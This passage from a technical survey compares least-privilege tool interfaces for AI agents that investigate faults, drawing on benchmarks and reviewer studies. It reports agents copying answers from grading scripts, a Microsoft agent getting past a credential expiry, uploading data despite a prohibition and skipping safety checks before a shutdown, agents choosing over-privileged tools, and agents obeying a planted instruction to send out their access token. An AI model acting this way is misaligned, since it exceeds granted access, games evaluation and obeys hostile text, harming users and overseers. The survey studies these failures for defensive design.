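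Tracing can also follow evidence after it leaves the agent's programs. In *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program then read it. The agent's application log did not record the read. Kernel tracing linked the write to the read in all 30 runs of each configuration, and slowed the work by 0.2% to 3.5%.

This largely answers the objection that a shell hides which files an agent opened, but Cui and colleagues' system can't detect memory-mapped access, in which a program reads a file as if it were part of memory. The system also links a program to everything its child programs touched, even if the program never used their output, so some connections in the record may be false.

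The trace is also too low-level for some questions. It can show that `grep` read a log file, but the reviewer needs the command and its output to find out which lines reached the model. If the evidence is in a database on another machine, the database server opens the files, and the agent's machine may show only a network connection. A typed query would name the table or customer. A reviewer who has to approve a command beforehand can't use the trace at all, because it doesn't exist until the command runs.

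### When typed calls are hard to inspect

Restricted programs can hide almost as much as shell commands, because they may return only a small part of what they read. Mak and colleagues suggest that such programs used less context than direct typed calls for this reason. In their tests, the median program made two typed calls, which their tool-use figures don't count. A log that left out these calls would show only the program and its final output, so a reviewer would again have to read code to work out what the program read.

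The harness can fix this by logging each typed call the program makes, such as all 20 calls to `read_log` if the program reads the payments log one minute at a time. The harness should also record which results reached the model, or a reviewer may assume the agent saw text that only its program processed.

Typed interfaces can also produce longer records. On TheAgentCompany, agents with only typed tools made a median of 14.0 calls per task, compared with 12.8 for agents with only Bash. The names, arguments and results of those calls came to 19,600 tokens, compared with 9,000 for Bash. Of the typed calls, 16.2% exactly repeated an earlier call in the same task, compared with 0.3% for Bash. On APEX-Agents, the gap in calls was wider (13.0 compared with 7.5), though only 1.7% of the typed calls were repeats. The agents with Bash also scored higher on both benchmarks.

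These counts probably overstate the reviewer's burden. Software can group exact repeats and sort typed calls by source or time range without interpreting any code. The comparison also counts each shell call as one item, although the median call on TheAgentCompany contained four commands. Mak and colleagues suggest that a shell may bundle repeated operations into one call, so the count may miss some of the repetition in shell use.

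A badly designed tool catalogue is no easier to inspect than a shell. For example, a tool `get_context(question)` that returns whatever seems relevant would have a name and a typed argument, but a reviewer who saw the call in the log could rule out almost nothing that it might have read. `execute_sql` and `run_python` from the previous section have the same problem because their main argument is a program.

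Reviewers can still inspect calls to a broad tool if the arguments are specific. The catalogue for TheAgentCompany has 60 tools with names such as `gitlab_get_issue`, so the name identifies the operation. Most applications in APEX-Agents have one general tool, such as `mail` or `sheets`, which takes the action as an argument. A reviewer can follow these calls if the log keeps every argument, but a summary that lists only tool names would not show whether the agent read a message or sent one.

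### What is known about human reviewers

No controlled study appears to have compared how quickly or accurately people review typed traces and shell traces. The claim that typed traces are easier to inspect therefore rests on the argument above and on indirect evidence. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) treats it as an open question whether seeing an agent's recorded steps changes how people review its code at all.

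In the closest experiment, *Can a domain-specific language improve program structure comprehension of data pipelines?* (Heltweg, Schwarz and Riehle, 2025), 57 students read short data-processing programs and put their steps in order. Each student read one program in Python and one in Jayvee, a restricted language that builds programs from typed blocks. They were more accurate with Jayvee, with a median score of 1.0 compared with 0.92 for Python, but their speed didn't differ significantly. This supports the idea that a restricted form helps readers, although reconstructing the order of steps in a program is different from judging an agent's conduct from a log.

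Survey evidence suggests that reviewers often check only the most visible details of a request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle agents' permission requests. About a third said they skim them, 31.8% check the file named in the request, and 25.2% focus on the command or title. Those details cover most of what matters in a well-designed typed call, but a shell command may open many files besides the one named.

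*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 20% said they log or audit the agents' actions, and about 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. A typed interface can write its log automatically, but someone still has to review the log.

Long records are tiring to read in any format, and *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents from their recorded steps, describes grading them by hand as exhausting and error-prone. A clearer display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of an agent's steps and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the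 agent was right. A tidy log of typed queries could plausibly have the same effect.

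## What goes wrong when an agent can read and run anything?

An agent with wide access can spoil an investigation by finding the answer somewhere other than in the evidence, even if it damages nothing. It can also cause harm while trying to finish an ordinary task.

### Right answers from the wrong source

Mak and colleagues tested agents in TheAgentCompany, their simulated software company, while developing their comparison of tool interfaces. A script grades each task, and the scripts are in a public online repository. Some agents with a shell took answers from the scripts instead of doing the work. Agents can also message simulated coworkers, played by another language model, for information, but some read the coworkers' files instead.

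Before the runs they reported, the researchers closed both routes by blocking network access to the repository and encrypting the coworkers' information so that an agent that opened it would learn nothing. Otherwise, the shortcuts could have made the comparison unfair by raising the shell agents' scores for reasons unrelated to how well they worked.

A grader that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a copied one. A correct answer is therefore good evidence of a sound investigation only if the agent had no other way to get it, or if the record shows where it came from. Suppose a company asks an agent to check whether its engineers found the true cause of an outage. If the agent can open the engineers' report, it may adopt their conclusion, and the company will mistake this for an independent finding.

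Typed reads can have the same fault. If `read_file` covers the folder that holds the engineers' report, the agent can still copy from the report. But someone has to choose which folders `read_file` covers and can leave that one out, and if the agent opens the report, the file's name will appear in the log.

When an agent has a shell, even listing what it could read is hard. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested coding agents on small programming tasks and kept the hidden tests where they couldn't read them. This worked, and a search of 807 recorded steps found no real attempt to read the tests. But in three runs an agent listed the programs running on its machine, and the list showed that a gate was blocking some requests. In another run, an agent printed its environment settings, which put secret keys for four AI vendors into the model's context. The harness had left the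 keys in the environment by mistake, and no agent used another vendor's key.

### Four incidents at Microsoft

In August 2026, Microsoft described four incidents involving Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. None involved an attacker, and a bounded read interface would probably have prevented two of them.

During an early test, the agent's temporary GitHub credential expired. The agent read the source code of its own harness, worked out how the harness signed in, and asked a researcher to complete a new login. It then saved the new credentials to disk for later use. Human involvement did not prevent this, because a person completed the login. If the agent had been limited to bounded queries, it could not have read the harness's code or written the file, so it could only have reported the expired credential.

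In another incident, the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the screenshot and read the reply. The screenshot was a test image, but a customer's data could have left the company the same way. The agent's prompt forbade the upload, but the network allowed it. A bounded interface would have prevented the upload because it has no query that sends a file to an arbitrary address. The agent would still have needed an approved tool in the catalogue to read the screenshot.

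Bounded queries might not have helped in the incident involving a customer's secret. The agent found a credential in the customer's code repository, quoted it in its findings, and stored it in memory with a note never to use it. This left the secret in two more places that nobody would routinely check when replacing old credentials. Investigations normally include searching repositories, and a bounded search could have returned the same line. The interface would have had to remove the secret before the model saw it. Microsoft is piloting this kind of redaction, which works only on secrets that the software recognises.

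A limit on reading would not have prevented the last incident. The agent was instructed to deallocate virtual machines, which shuts them down and releases their hardware, but only after five safety checks. The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. It was authorized to deallocate the machine and had read nothing improper. Preventing this requires a limit on actions, such as code that blocks deallocation until all five checks have passed.

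Microsoft had an approval policy at the time, but the agent deallocated the machine by a route the policy didn't cover, which is a failure of complete mediation. Microsoft has since moved its controls outside the environment the agent can change, but even then it found an action that was blocked in one tool and available through another.

Microsoft chose these cases to explain its redesign and gives no figure for how often such cases occur. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The incidents identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

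### Choosing more access than the task needs

Agents also tend to use more access than they need when they have a choice. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents and found that 6 did this in over 30% of cases. Parkinson and colleagues cite this figure.

The study uses 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools. Three tools have lower privilege and three have higher, and any of the six can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in a company's records. It can use the normal personnel tools, which check and log the change, or tools that write directly to the database and skip the checks. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the lower-privilege tools were sufficient, because otherwise choosing a stronger one might be reasonable.

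The agent has five turns, and the lower-privilege tools at first return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. Choosing a tool counts as over-privileged if a sufficient tool with lower privilege exists that the agent has not yet ruled out at that step, which in practice means one it hasn't tried.

The table gives the rates for seven of the models. The last column covers the 99 scenarios in which the stronger tools exposed more data than the task required. These scenarios most closely resemble an agent gathering evidence.

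| Model | Over-privileged choice, all scenarios | Over-privileged choice, data scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.0% |

Much of this behaviour followed errors. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios. In 13 others it switched to one after trying a single lower-privilege tool, and in 35 after trying two. The errors were temporary and a third suitable tool was still available, though a busy engineer might also have switched after two failures.

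General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. On a separate test of harmful tasks, the first model's score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and the second's from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the first model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the second's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the tool-choice scenarios contain no harmful requests. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

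The tools were simulated and all of these models are now well behind the best available, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current agent would over-reach. The effect of errors still matters for interface design. Some builders give an agent typed queries and keep a shell as a fallback, so when a log query times out, the agent may turn to the shell when it could have repeated the query.

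### Showing agents the privilege of their tools

An agent may choose a stronger tool because nothing tells it which tools are stronger. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this by labelling each tool's description with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models, with and without the labels, and with and without an instruction to use the least privilege and retry at the same level first. As a control, they added labels in the same format that gave only a response time.

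The labels reduced over-privileged choices on every model that made them at a measurable rate. The largest reduction, 19.3 percentage points, was on Qwen3.5-397B.

| What Qwen3.5-397B received | Used a stronger tool before trying every weaker one | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times (control) | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
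| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The middle column shows that labels alone mostly delayed the use of stronger tools. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With labels, it tried all three weaker tools, got an error from each and then used the same stronger tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

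Most of the other models also did better with both, and seven of the eight models finished a larger share of scenarios without a stronger tool. But five of the eight finished less than a third of scenarios this way, even in the best condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low share is misleading because the model often tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That counts as an unfinished task, but it may be the right thing for an investigator with access to sensitive data to do.

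When Parkinson and colleagues also ran the three smaller models without any errors, two of them, both Qwen3 models, used a stronger tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. An interface that retries requests after temporary errors before reporting them would probably prevent many of these escalations, although nobody has tested this on the larger models.

Labels can also mislead. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, most of the effect remained, so a model may well follow a wrong label. The labels would have to come from a source an attacker can't edit. The researchers describe them as a lightweight addition to enforcement, not a substitute for it.

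### Written rules and enforced ones

Many software teams put a file of written rules in a project for coding agents to read. Dhuri compared such a file with a gate, a filter that sits between the agent and a simulated service. The gate blocks listed requests, logs each attempt, and contains no language model. The main rules file was 278 words long, and other versions added a rule covering the boundaries that the agents weren't supposed to cross.

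The comparison covered three agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. One boundary covered an old route into the service, marked "do not use", that would complete the job after the approved route rejected it. Another covered a destructive administrative command. Dhuri turned off the agents' own permission prompts to measure only the effects of the file and the gate.

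Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs with the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. The gate blocked every such request. In 45 runs with no gate and a file containing no relevant rules, the same kinds of request reached the service 7 times, and the service refused 3 of them. OpenCode made all 5 attempts with the gate and 6 of the 7 requests without it, so the results are weak evidence about agents in general.

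Because of an error in Dhuri's script, every run with the rules file at these boundaries also had the gate, so the experiment can't show how well the file would have worked alone. The file may have had some influence. OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all 5 runs without the file, but tried to use one in only 1 of 5 runs with it, and the gate stopped that attempt. This is a small study by one researcher, but its results are consistent with the much larger difference that Millstone and colleagues found between prompt rules and code.

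Another weakness of written rules, for which the study gives clearer evidence, is that agents interpret them differently. One line of the file required a safeguard against processing the same request twice, and another required agents to do exactly what the task specified. On ordinary programming tasks, Codex CLI added the safeguard where the task hadn't specified it, and its score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points with the same file. A rule such as "read only the logs relevant to the incident" leaves even more room for interpretation, whereas a gate applies the same limit to every agent.

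Dhuri's gate worked because he could list the forbidden requests in advance. It allowed every other request, a design Saltzer and Schroeder advised against.

### Hostile text in permitted evidence

Narrow access doesn't stop hostile text from reaching the model when that text is part of the evidence. Dhuri also planted an instruction telling the agent to send its access token to a particular address. The instruction was in material agents had good reason to read: a documentation file, a code comment, a data file, a project's introductory page and a reply from the service.

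Without the gate, agents sent a request to that address in 3 of 15 runs, and 2 of those requests included the token. Behind the gate, they tried in 3 of 30 runs, and the gate blocked those attempts. Agents pointed out the planted instruction in 27 of the 45 runs but sometimes followed it anyway. In one run, OpenCode sent the token and then wrote that the documentation had made the step sound harmless. It said it had complied because the address belonged to the local service.

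A bounded query could have returned most of these texts. The agent would have requested a permitted file, received it in full and left a normal log entry. Microsoft warns that untrusted people can write to every channel its agent reads, including logs. Servers often log part of what customers send, so a stranger may be able to put text into the evidence without breaking into anything.

Narrow access can limit what an agent does after it reads a harmful instruction. In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which an instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A credential that could read only the public repository would have prevented this, even though the agent would still have read the instruction.

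An investigating agent can do harm without further access, because people act on its conclusion. In the payments example, someone might add a line to the log saying that engineers have already traced the timeouts to the card network and that nobody should restart the server. The agent might believe it and report the wrong cause. A gate wouldn't block any of the agent's queries, because they would all be permitted.

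If a query returns only a count, or which of two events came first, the result can't carry an instruction to the model. But most investigations require reading some text, such as an error message. Even a count can be false, because anyone who can write to the log can change the number of timeouts by adding lines.

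## How much investigative power does a narrow interface cost?

An agent's investigative power is how often it finds the evidence a question requires and uses it correctly, and at what cost. A narrow interface usually reduces this power. In comparisons published in 2026, the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, though some weaker models do better with typed tools than with free code.

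The results vary partly because some researchers changed only how the agent reads, while others also took away actions, such as running a program. A bounded query interface only lets the agent read, so the studies that changed only reading are the best guide to how much investigative power the agent would lose.

### Ranked search and terminal tools

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of searching a fixed collection of documents. With ranked search, a retriever usually shows the agent only a short preview of each result. With direct corpus interaction, the agent searches the raw files using terminal tools such as `grep`, which prints every line containing a pattern. The agent's only task is to find an answer, so the comparison tests only read access.

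The main test used BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 hard research questions and a collection of about 100,000 documents. One question gives a dozen clues about a football match, including the score, the single yellow card and the scorer's later remark that his goal owed more to technique than to power. The agent has to identify the match, work out which player on the losing side the question refers to, and name his club.

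With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent answered 69.0% of the questions correctly using ranked search and 80.0% using terminal tools, while the cost of the whole run fell by 29.4%, from $1,440 to $1,016. However, the terminal agent ran in Claude Code and the ranked-search agent in the benchmark's own pipeline, so the different harnesses may account for some of the 11-point gap.

A smaller test on 100 of the questions also included an interface between ranked search and a shell. The model was GPT-5.4 nano.

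| Interface | Correct answers | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ranked by keywords | 32% | 19 | $0.053 |
| Search ranked by meaning | 45% | 18 | $0.050 |
| File reading plus pattern search | 61% | 19 | $0.036 |
| Open Bash shell | 73% | 35 | $0.102 |

The agent most relevant to least privilege could read files and search for patterns but could not run programs. It scored 16 points higher than the better ranked-search agent and cost the least. The agent with an open shell scored another 12 points higher but cost nearly three times as much.

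Those last 12 points are uncertain because they amount to 12 questions. Smaller changes to the harness also moved the score by almost as much. Li and colleagues ran the shell agent with five policies for trimming tool results in its context, and it scored between 69% and 77%.

In the same runs, the shell agent scored 72% with no trimming, 75% when the harness cut each result at 50,000 characters, and 69% when it cut each result at 20,000. These differences are too small to show whether a size cap helps or hurts, but caps of this size clearly don't cause a large drop in score. SAURON's limit of 24,000 characters for a complete response is in the same range.

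*Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compares pattern search with search by meaning on 116 questions about long chat histories, using four harnesses. When results went straight into the model's context, pattern search was more accurate for every combination of harness and model.

### Reaching a document and finding the passage

Li and colleagues use two measures, coverage and localization, to explain the advantage of terminal tools. Both concern the gold documents, the ones that contain the evidence for a question.

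Coverage measures whether the agent reached the right documents. It can be the share of gold documents that appeared anywhere in the agent's results, or whether at least one did.

Localization measures how far the agent narrowed down each gold document it reached. The calculation divides the document into segments of equal length. If the document has *b* segments and the agent's excerpt has *a* segments, the excerpt scores

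1 − log *a* / log *b*

An excerpt of one segment scores 1, and the whole document scores 0. The calculation averages the scores of the agent's best excerpts, one from each gold document it reached.

Suppose a question has two gold documents, each 100 segments long. A ranked search returns a ten-segment preview of each, so its coverage is 100% and its localization is 1 − log 10 / log 100, or 0.5. A shell agent finds one of the documents and prints only the segment that contains a crucial date, so its coverage is 50% and its localization is 1. If that date is enough to answer the question, the shell agent can succeed despite its lower coverage.

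On the 100 questions, the agent that searched by meaning reached an average of 56.7% of the gold documents, and the agent with the open shell reached 28.0%. They reached at least one gold document on a similar share of questions, 74% and 70%. But the shell agent scored 48.4 out of 100 on localization, compared with 21.7 for the search agent. Li and colleagues conclude that the shell agent got more out of each document. After finding a useful document, it could search inside the text, read the lines around a match, and use a new name from those lines in its next search.

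This account is plausible, but the localization score is weak evidence for it. `grep` prints single lines, while a retriever returns longer previews, so pattern search would score well even if the agent used the text badly. A matching line also counts if it comes from the wrong part of the right document. The score therefore shows that the excerpts were short, but they may not have been useful.

The answers themselves are better evidence. In the main test, there were 176 questions that only the terminal agent answered correctly and 76 that only the ranked-search agent did. On the 176, the ranked search had usually found something relevant:

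- On 34 questions, it returned no gold document.
- On 83, it returned some of them.
- On 59, it returned all of them, and the agent still got the answer wrong.

Better ranking would not have helped with those last 59 questions. The agent might have done better with a way to open a document and search inside it, which a bounded interface can provide.

The shell agent's commands also suggest that it didn't need most of what a shell offers. Of its 3,168 commands in the smaller test, 56.2% were pattern searches with the output cut to the first few lines, 20.6% were pattern searches filtered by a second pattern, and 6.3% were plain searches for one keyword. Only 2.4% ran Python code, and 0.1% printed a whole file. A typed search tool with arguments for two patterns and a limit could handle most of these commands. The rare commands may still have mattered most on the hardest questions.

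### Larger collections

Terminal tools became much less effective as the document collection grew. Li and colleagues added unrelated web pages to the BrowseComp-Plus collection and ran the Claude Code agent on 100 questions. When the collection doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 documents, average tool calls per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9, the cost more than doubled, and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent ran out of tool calls on 20 questions.

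This is probably because each added page can add irrelevant matches, and `grep` doesn't rank its results by relevance. The experiment covered only the terminal agent at these sizes, so it doesn't show how large a collection must be before ranked search becomes the better choice.

The size of a collection matters less when the question contains something exact to search for. In *GrepSeek*, Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to search with shell commands. Seven of their eight question sets used a Wikipedia collection of 21 million short passages. The model's average score was 0.523, compared with 0.495 for the same model trained to use the best ranked search. Speed was not a serious obstacle, because an auxiliary index that picks out passages worth scanning cut the average search time from 5.39 seconds to 0.07 without changing the results.

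Ranked search scored higher on three of the eight sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on PopQA, where it scored 0.510 and the shell-trained model 0.486. Some of the failures occurred because an exact search for a name spelled without its accent doesn't match a passage that includes the accent. `grep` also lists matches in file order, so passing mentions of a person may fill the first screen before the article about that person appears. BridgeScope's lookup of stored values addresses the spelling problem in databases.

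### Office work with five interfaces

Mak and colleagues tested a wider range of work. They gave agents five interfaces on the software-company tasks in TheAgentCompany and the professional tasks in APEX-Agents. The shell had a much larger advantage on one benchmark than on the other. The table shows the average score and estimated cost per task.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
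|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9%, $1.20 | 45.3%, $0.66 | 41.1%, $0.73 | 39.8%, $0.52 |
| Restricted programs | 52.9%, $0.64 | 45.1%, $0.54 | 40.1%, $0.61 | 37.8%, $0.48 |
| Bash | 69.4%, $0.37 | 67.1%, $0.56 | 48.5%, $0.48 | 44.6%, $0.40 |
| Bash and typed tools | 67.2%, $0.55 | 66.3%, $0.60 | 47.2%, $0.60 | 45.5%, $0.42 |
| Bash with saved scripts | 67.1%, $0.35 | 66.4%, $0.61 | 46.9%, $0.50 | 45.9%, $0.44 |

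In paired comparisons using the same task and model, Bash scored an average of 24.6 points more than typed tools on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval 20.6 to 29.0). It did better in 161 of the 348 pairs, worse in 15 and equally well in the rest. On APEX-Agents, its advantage was 6.2 points (interval 3.6 to 8.7).

Restricted programs scored 3.5 points higher than direct typed calls on TheAgentCompany and 1.5 points lower on APEX-Agents. The APEX-Agents difference could easily be due to chance. Adding typed tools to Bash made no detectable difference on either benchmark.

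Typed tools were also the most expensive interface for both models on both benchmarks. An agent with a narrow interface can therefore find less and cost more to run, even though each query returns a limited amount.

But the 24.6-point gap doesn't measure the effect of bounded reading alone, because many of the tasks require the agent to change something, such as committing code or sending a message. Judging by their names, 27 of the 60 typed tools for TheAgentCompany write, send or delete. None of the 60 runs a program, so an agent asked to repair code can edit a file but can't test the result. The shell's advantage was greatest in software engineering, as one would expect if actions missing from the typed tools caused part of the gap.

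The score gap also depends on the quality of the tool catalogue. TheAgentCompany came without typed tools for language models, so Mak and colleagues built the 60 tools themselves. These cover the functions the tasks seemed to need, but not everything an agent can reach from the shell. Agents using typed tools failed mainly because they left work incomplete or hit access and environment errors. A better catalogue might have prevented some of those failures, so the score gap combines the effects of narrow access, gaps in the catalogue and lost actions.

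The results for restricted programs help to separate these causes. These programs can combine many typed calls, so if agents did badly with typed tools mainly because they had to make one call at a time, the programs should have removed most of the gap. They removed only 3.5 points of it on TheAgentCompany, so most of the gap probably came from things the catalogue could not do. But the models may also have written poor programs, since only 65.2% of the programs on that benchmark reported success, compared with 93.3% of direct typed calls.

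APEX-Agents is closer to an investigation because most of its tasks require a written answer based on a set of files. Its 20 typed tools came with the benchmark. The 6.2-point gap there is probably a better estimate of how much performance an agent that mainly reads loses with typed tools. Results on corporate law tasks, which include contract review, differed least between interfaces. Across APEX-Agents, missed requirements, misapplied professional rules, and wrong numbers or formats were common with all five interfaces, and shell access does little to correct an agent's misunderstanding of a document.

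### Finding the faulty service

Fault diagnosis is a cleaner test because the agent only has to analyse data and name a cause. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 375 cases from three test systems, each made up of many small services. In every case, one service had a deliberately introduced fault, such as a memory problem or a network delay. The agent had to name the service and the type of fault from measurements such as processor use.

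It received the same data through different interfaces. One let it write any Python code. The others offered typed tools that did increasing amounts of the work:

- **Metric queries** return the readings for a chosen service, measurement and time window, or a summary such as the average.
- **Analysis tools** find unusual readings, sudden changes and relationships between measurements.
- **Diagnostic tools** rank the services most likely to be at fault.

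These are the results for Qwen3.7-Plus, the strongest model in the study.

| Interface | Correct service named first | Correct fault type | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Python | 85.4% | 41.4% | 88.6 seconds |
| Metric queries | 52.7% | 24.3% | 51.4 seconds |
| Analysis tools | 68.8% | 44.4% | 52.8 seconds |
| Diagnostic tools | 82.8% | 45.6% | 35.8 seconds |

Metric queries most resemble the bounded queries in a catalogue like SAURON's. With them, the agent scored 32.7 points lower at finding the faulty service, and lost actions can't explain the difference. The agent seems to have done worse because it had to choose what to look at before it knew what mattered. In the largest system, with 64 services and about 200 measurements per case, it named the right service only 28.3% of the time. In 30.1% of those runs, it never considered the faulty service at all. With Python, it scored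 78.9% on the same system, probably because a program can compare every measurement at once.

The diagnostic tools do that comparison in code written and checked beforehand. They came within 2.6 points of Python, took less than half the time and were slightly better at identifying the type of fault. A fixed list of typed tools can therefore be almost as powerful as free code when the tools do enough of the analysis.

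The disadvantage is that the agent has to trust a ranking and may not see what it is based on. When it also had metric queries, it could check the suggestions. It corrected a wrong suggestion in 5.3% of runs, up from 2.7%, but also abandoned a right one in 5.8%, up from 4.2%. Overall accuracy rose by less than a point, to 83.6%. Analysis tools were less helpful as a check. When the agent had them alongside the diagnostic tools, it abandoned a right suggestion in 9.3% of runs, and accuracy fell to 78.2%.

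Tools that select evidence in advance can also leave out what matters. *LogDx-CI* (2026), a 35-case benchmark, tests software that shortens logs before a model diagnoses the failure. When one such program shortened the logs, models gave a confident wrong diagnosis in about 13% of cases. Luo and colleagues tested only five types of fault, all well known, so their diagnostic tools might do much worse on a fault that nobody anticipated.

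### When the evidence is out of reach

A flexible interface is little help if it can't reach the evidence an investigation needs. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes how Claude Code investigated eight database incidents in a live system that sends marketing messages. About two-thirds of the agent's tool calls were shell commands. It could read all the code and run tests in development, but in production it could search only some of the logs, and a person had to run each database query.

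Five of the incidents depended on how simultaneous operations interacted. In all five, the agent's first diagnosis was wrong and it lacked some evidence from production. Missing access was the only obstacle in one incident, but the agent also made a reasoning error in each of the other four. While investigating slow message sending, for example, it tested and rejected six causes before finding the real one, a limit in a settings file that it could have read from the start.

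One incident involved a deadlock, in which two database operations each wait for a lock that the other holds. The database's report lists every process involved, but the application's log cut the report off at a fixed length. The agent could see that one process was waiting, but not what was blocking it. The complete report was in the database server's log, which the agent couldn't read. The agent therefore left the cause in place and wrote code to retry after a deadlock, and that code introduced another fault.

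In another incident, the agent needed to know which operation was currently holding a lock. Since it couldn't query the database, it wrote a small probe, which the team released into production. The restriction on reading led to a change in the live system, a worse outcome for least privilege than allowing a read-only query for current locks.

Pinto recommends a read-only, audited query layer that covers locks, running queries and complete deadlock reports. The evidence covers ten days on one system, with no controlled comparison, and Pinto both directed the agent and classified its errors. About 79% of the model calls went to an open-weight DeepSeek model, so a stronger model might have avoided some of the mistakes, but better reasoning could not have recovered the missing half of the deadlock report. A few bounded queries to the right sources would probably have helped this agent more than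 a less restricted shell.

### When free code or a shell makes results worse

An agent benefits from writing free-form code only if its model can do it well. Luo and colleagues also tested three weaker models, and all of them found the faulty service more often with typed tools than with Python. The smallest, Qwen3-8B, scored 14.8% with Python, 29.3% with metric queries, and 59.6% with both metric queries and analysis tools. Adding the diagnostic tools reduced its score to 45.7%. The model hardly ever used them, but the longer tool list seemed to disrupt its work, and it made more malformed calls.

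Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) found a different problem in *MYPCBENCH*, which gave agents 184 personal-assistant tasks on a simulated desktop, such as sending a payment or booking a table. Some agents could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, and others also had a shell. In a preliminary run, adding a shell without guidance lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 24 points. Agents set up this way tended to work out an answer in the shell and stop, without carrying out the task in the applications.

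A short instruction fixed this. When told to use the shell for reading and the screen for doing what the user had asked, GPT-5.5 scored 3.6 points higher with the shell than without it. The original loss may not apply to an agent that only investigates, since it has no visible task to skip. But Qwen 3.5 9B dropped 13.2 points, from 20.2% to 7.0%, even with guidance. It often mixed up the two tools' formats and produced calls that the harness couldn't execute, which could happen in any kind of work, including investigation.

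Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 desktop tasks in *MCPWorld*. It completed 53.2% with typed tools and 70.7% with screen control and a shell. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the shell, and the model is long out of date. But 48% of the failures with typed tools occurred because no tool covered a function the task needed, and Mak and colleagues' catalogue may have the same weakness.

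### What makes the cost large or small

A narrow interface tends to greatly reduce an agent's investigative power when the agent has to compare many items to find the one that matters. Suppose card payments are failing and the agent wants to know which of 300 shops has the most failures. With only `read_log`, it has to page through the whole log and keep count, and it may run out of queries before it finishes. A short program could count the failures for every shop in one call. A typed tool that counts log entries by shop could do the same, but only if someone had already built it.

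The loss of investigative power therefore depends heavily on whether the builder can predict the questions. SAURON works from a list of criteria, so its designers could provide a query for each common kind of check. But an engineer looking into a new kind of failure can't say beforehand which comparison will reveal it. A fixed catalogue of queries is likely to be most limiting in those cases, so tests on familiar faults will underestimate the loss.

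A narrow interface usually limits an investigation less when the evidence is text that the agent has to read and judge. If the question depends on one clause in a contract, an agent that can find and open the contract has nearly everything it needs. Ranked search alone may still not be enough, because a preview can end before the clause. In a very large collection, the agent may need ranked search to find the contract and pattern search to find the clause.

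The model's effect on how much investigative power is lost is harder to predict. A weak model may lose nothing without free-form code, because it couldn't use it properly. Stronger models write better programs, which should increase the advantage of a shell, but they may also plan better sequences of typed queries. The models in these comparisons are weaker than the best now available, so the size of the gap for a current model is uncertain.

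## Can an agent keep the power of a shell without open access?

An agent can keep much of a shell's power without access to everything a shell can reach. A builder can restrict what the agent can read but not its tools, or restrict the tools and let the agent combine them in programs. The agent can also work on a frozen copy or inside a sealed machine, or request more access when it needs it. These designs limit different things, and some leave a weaker record of what the agent read than a log of bounded queries.

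### A shell inside a selected set of documents

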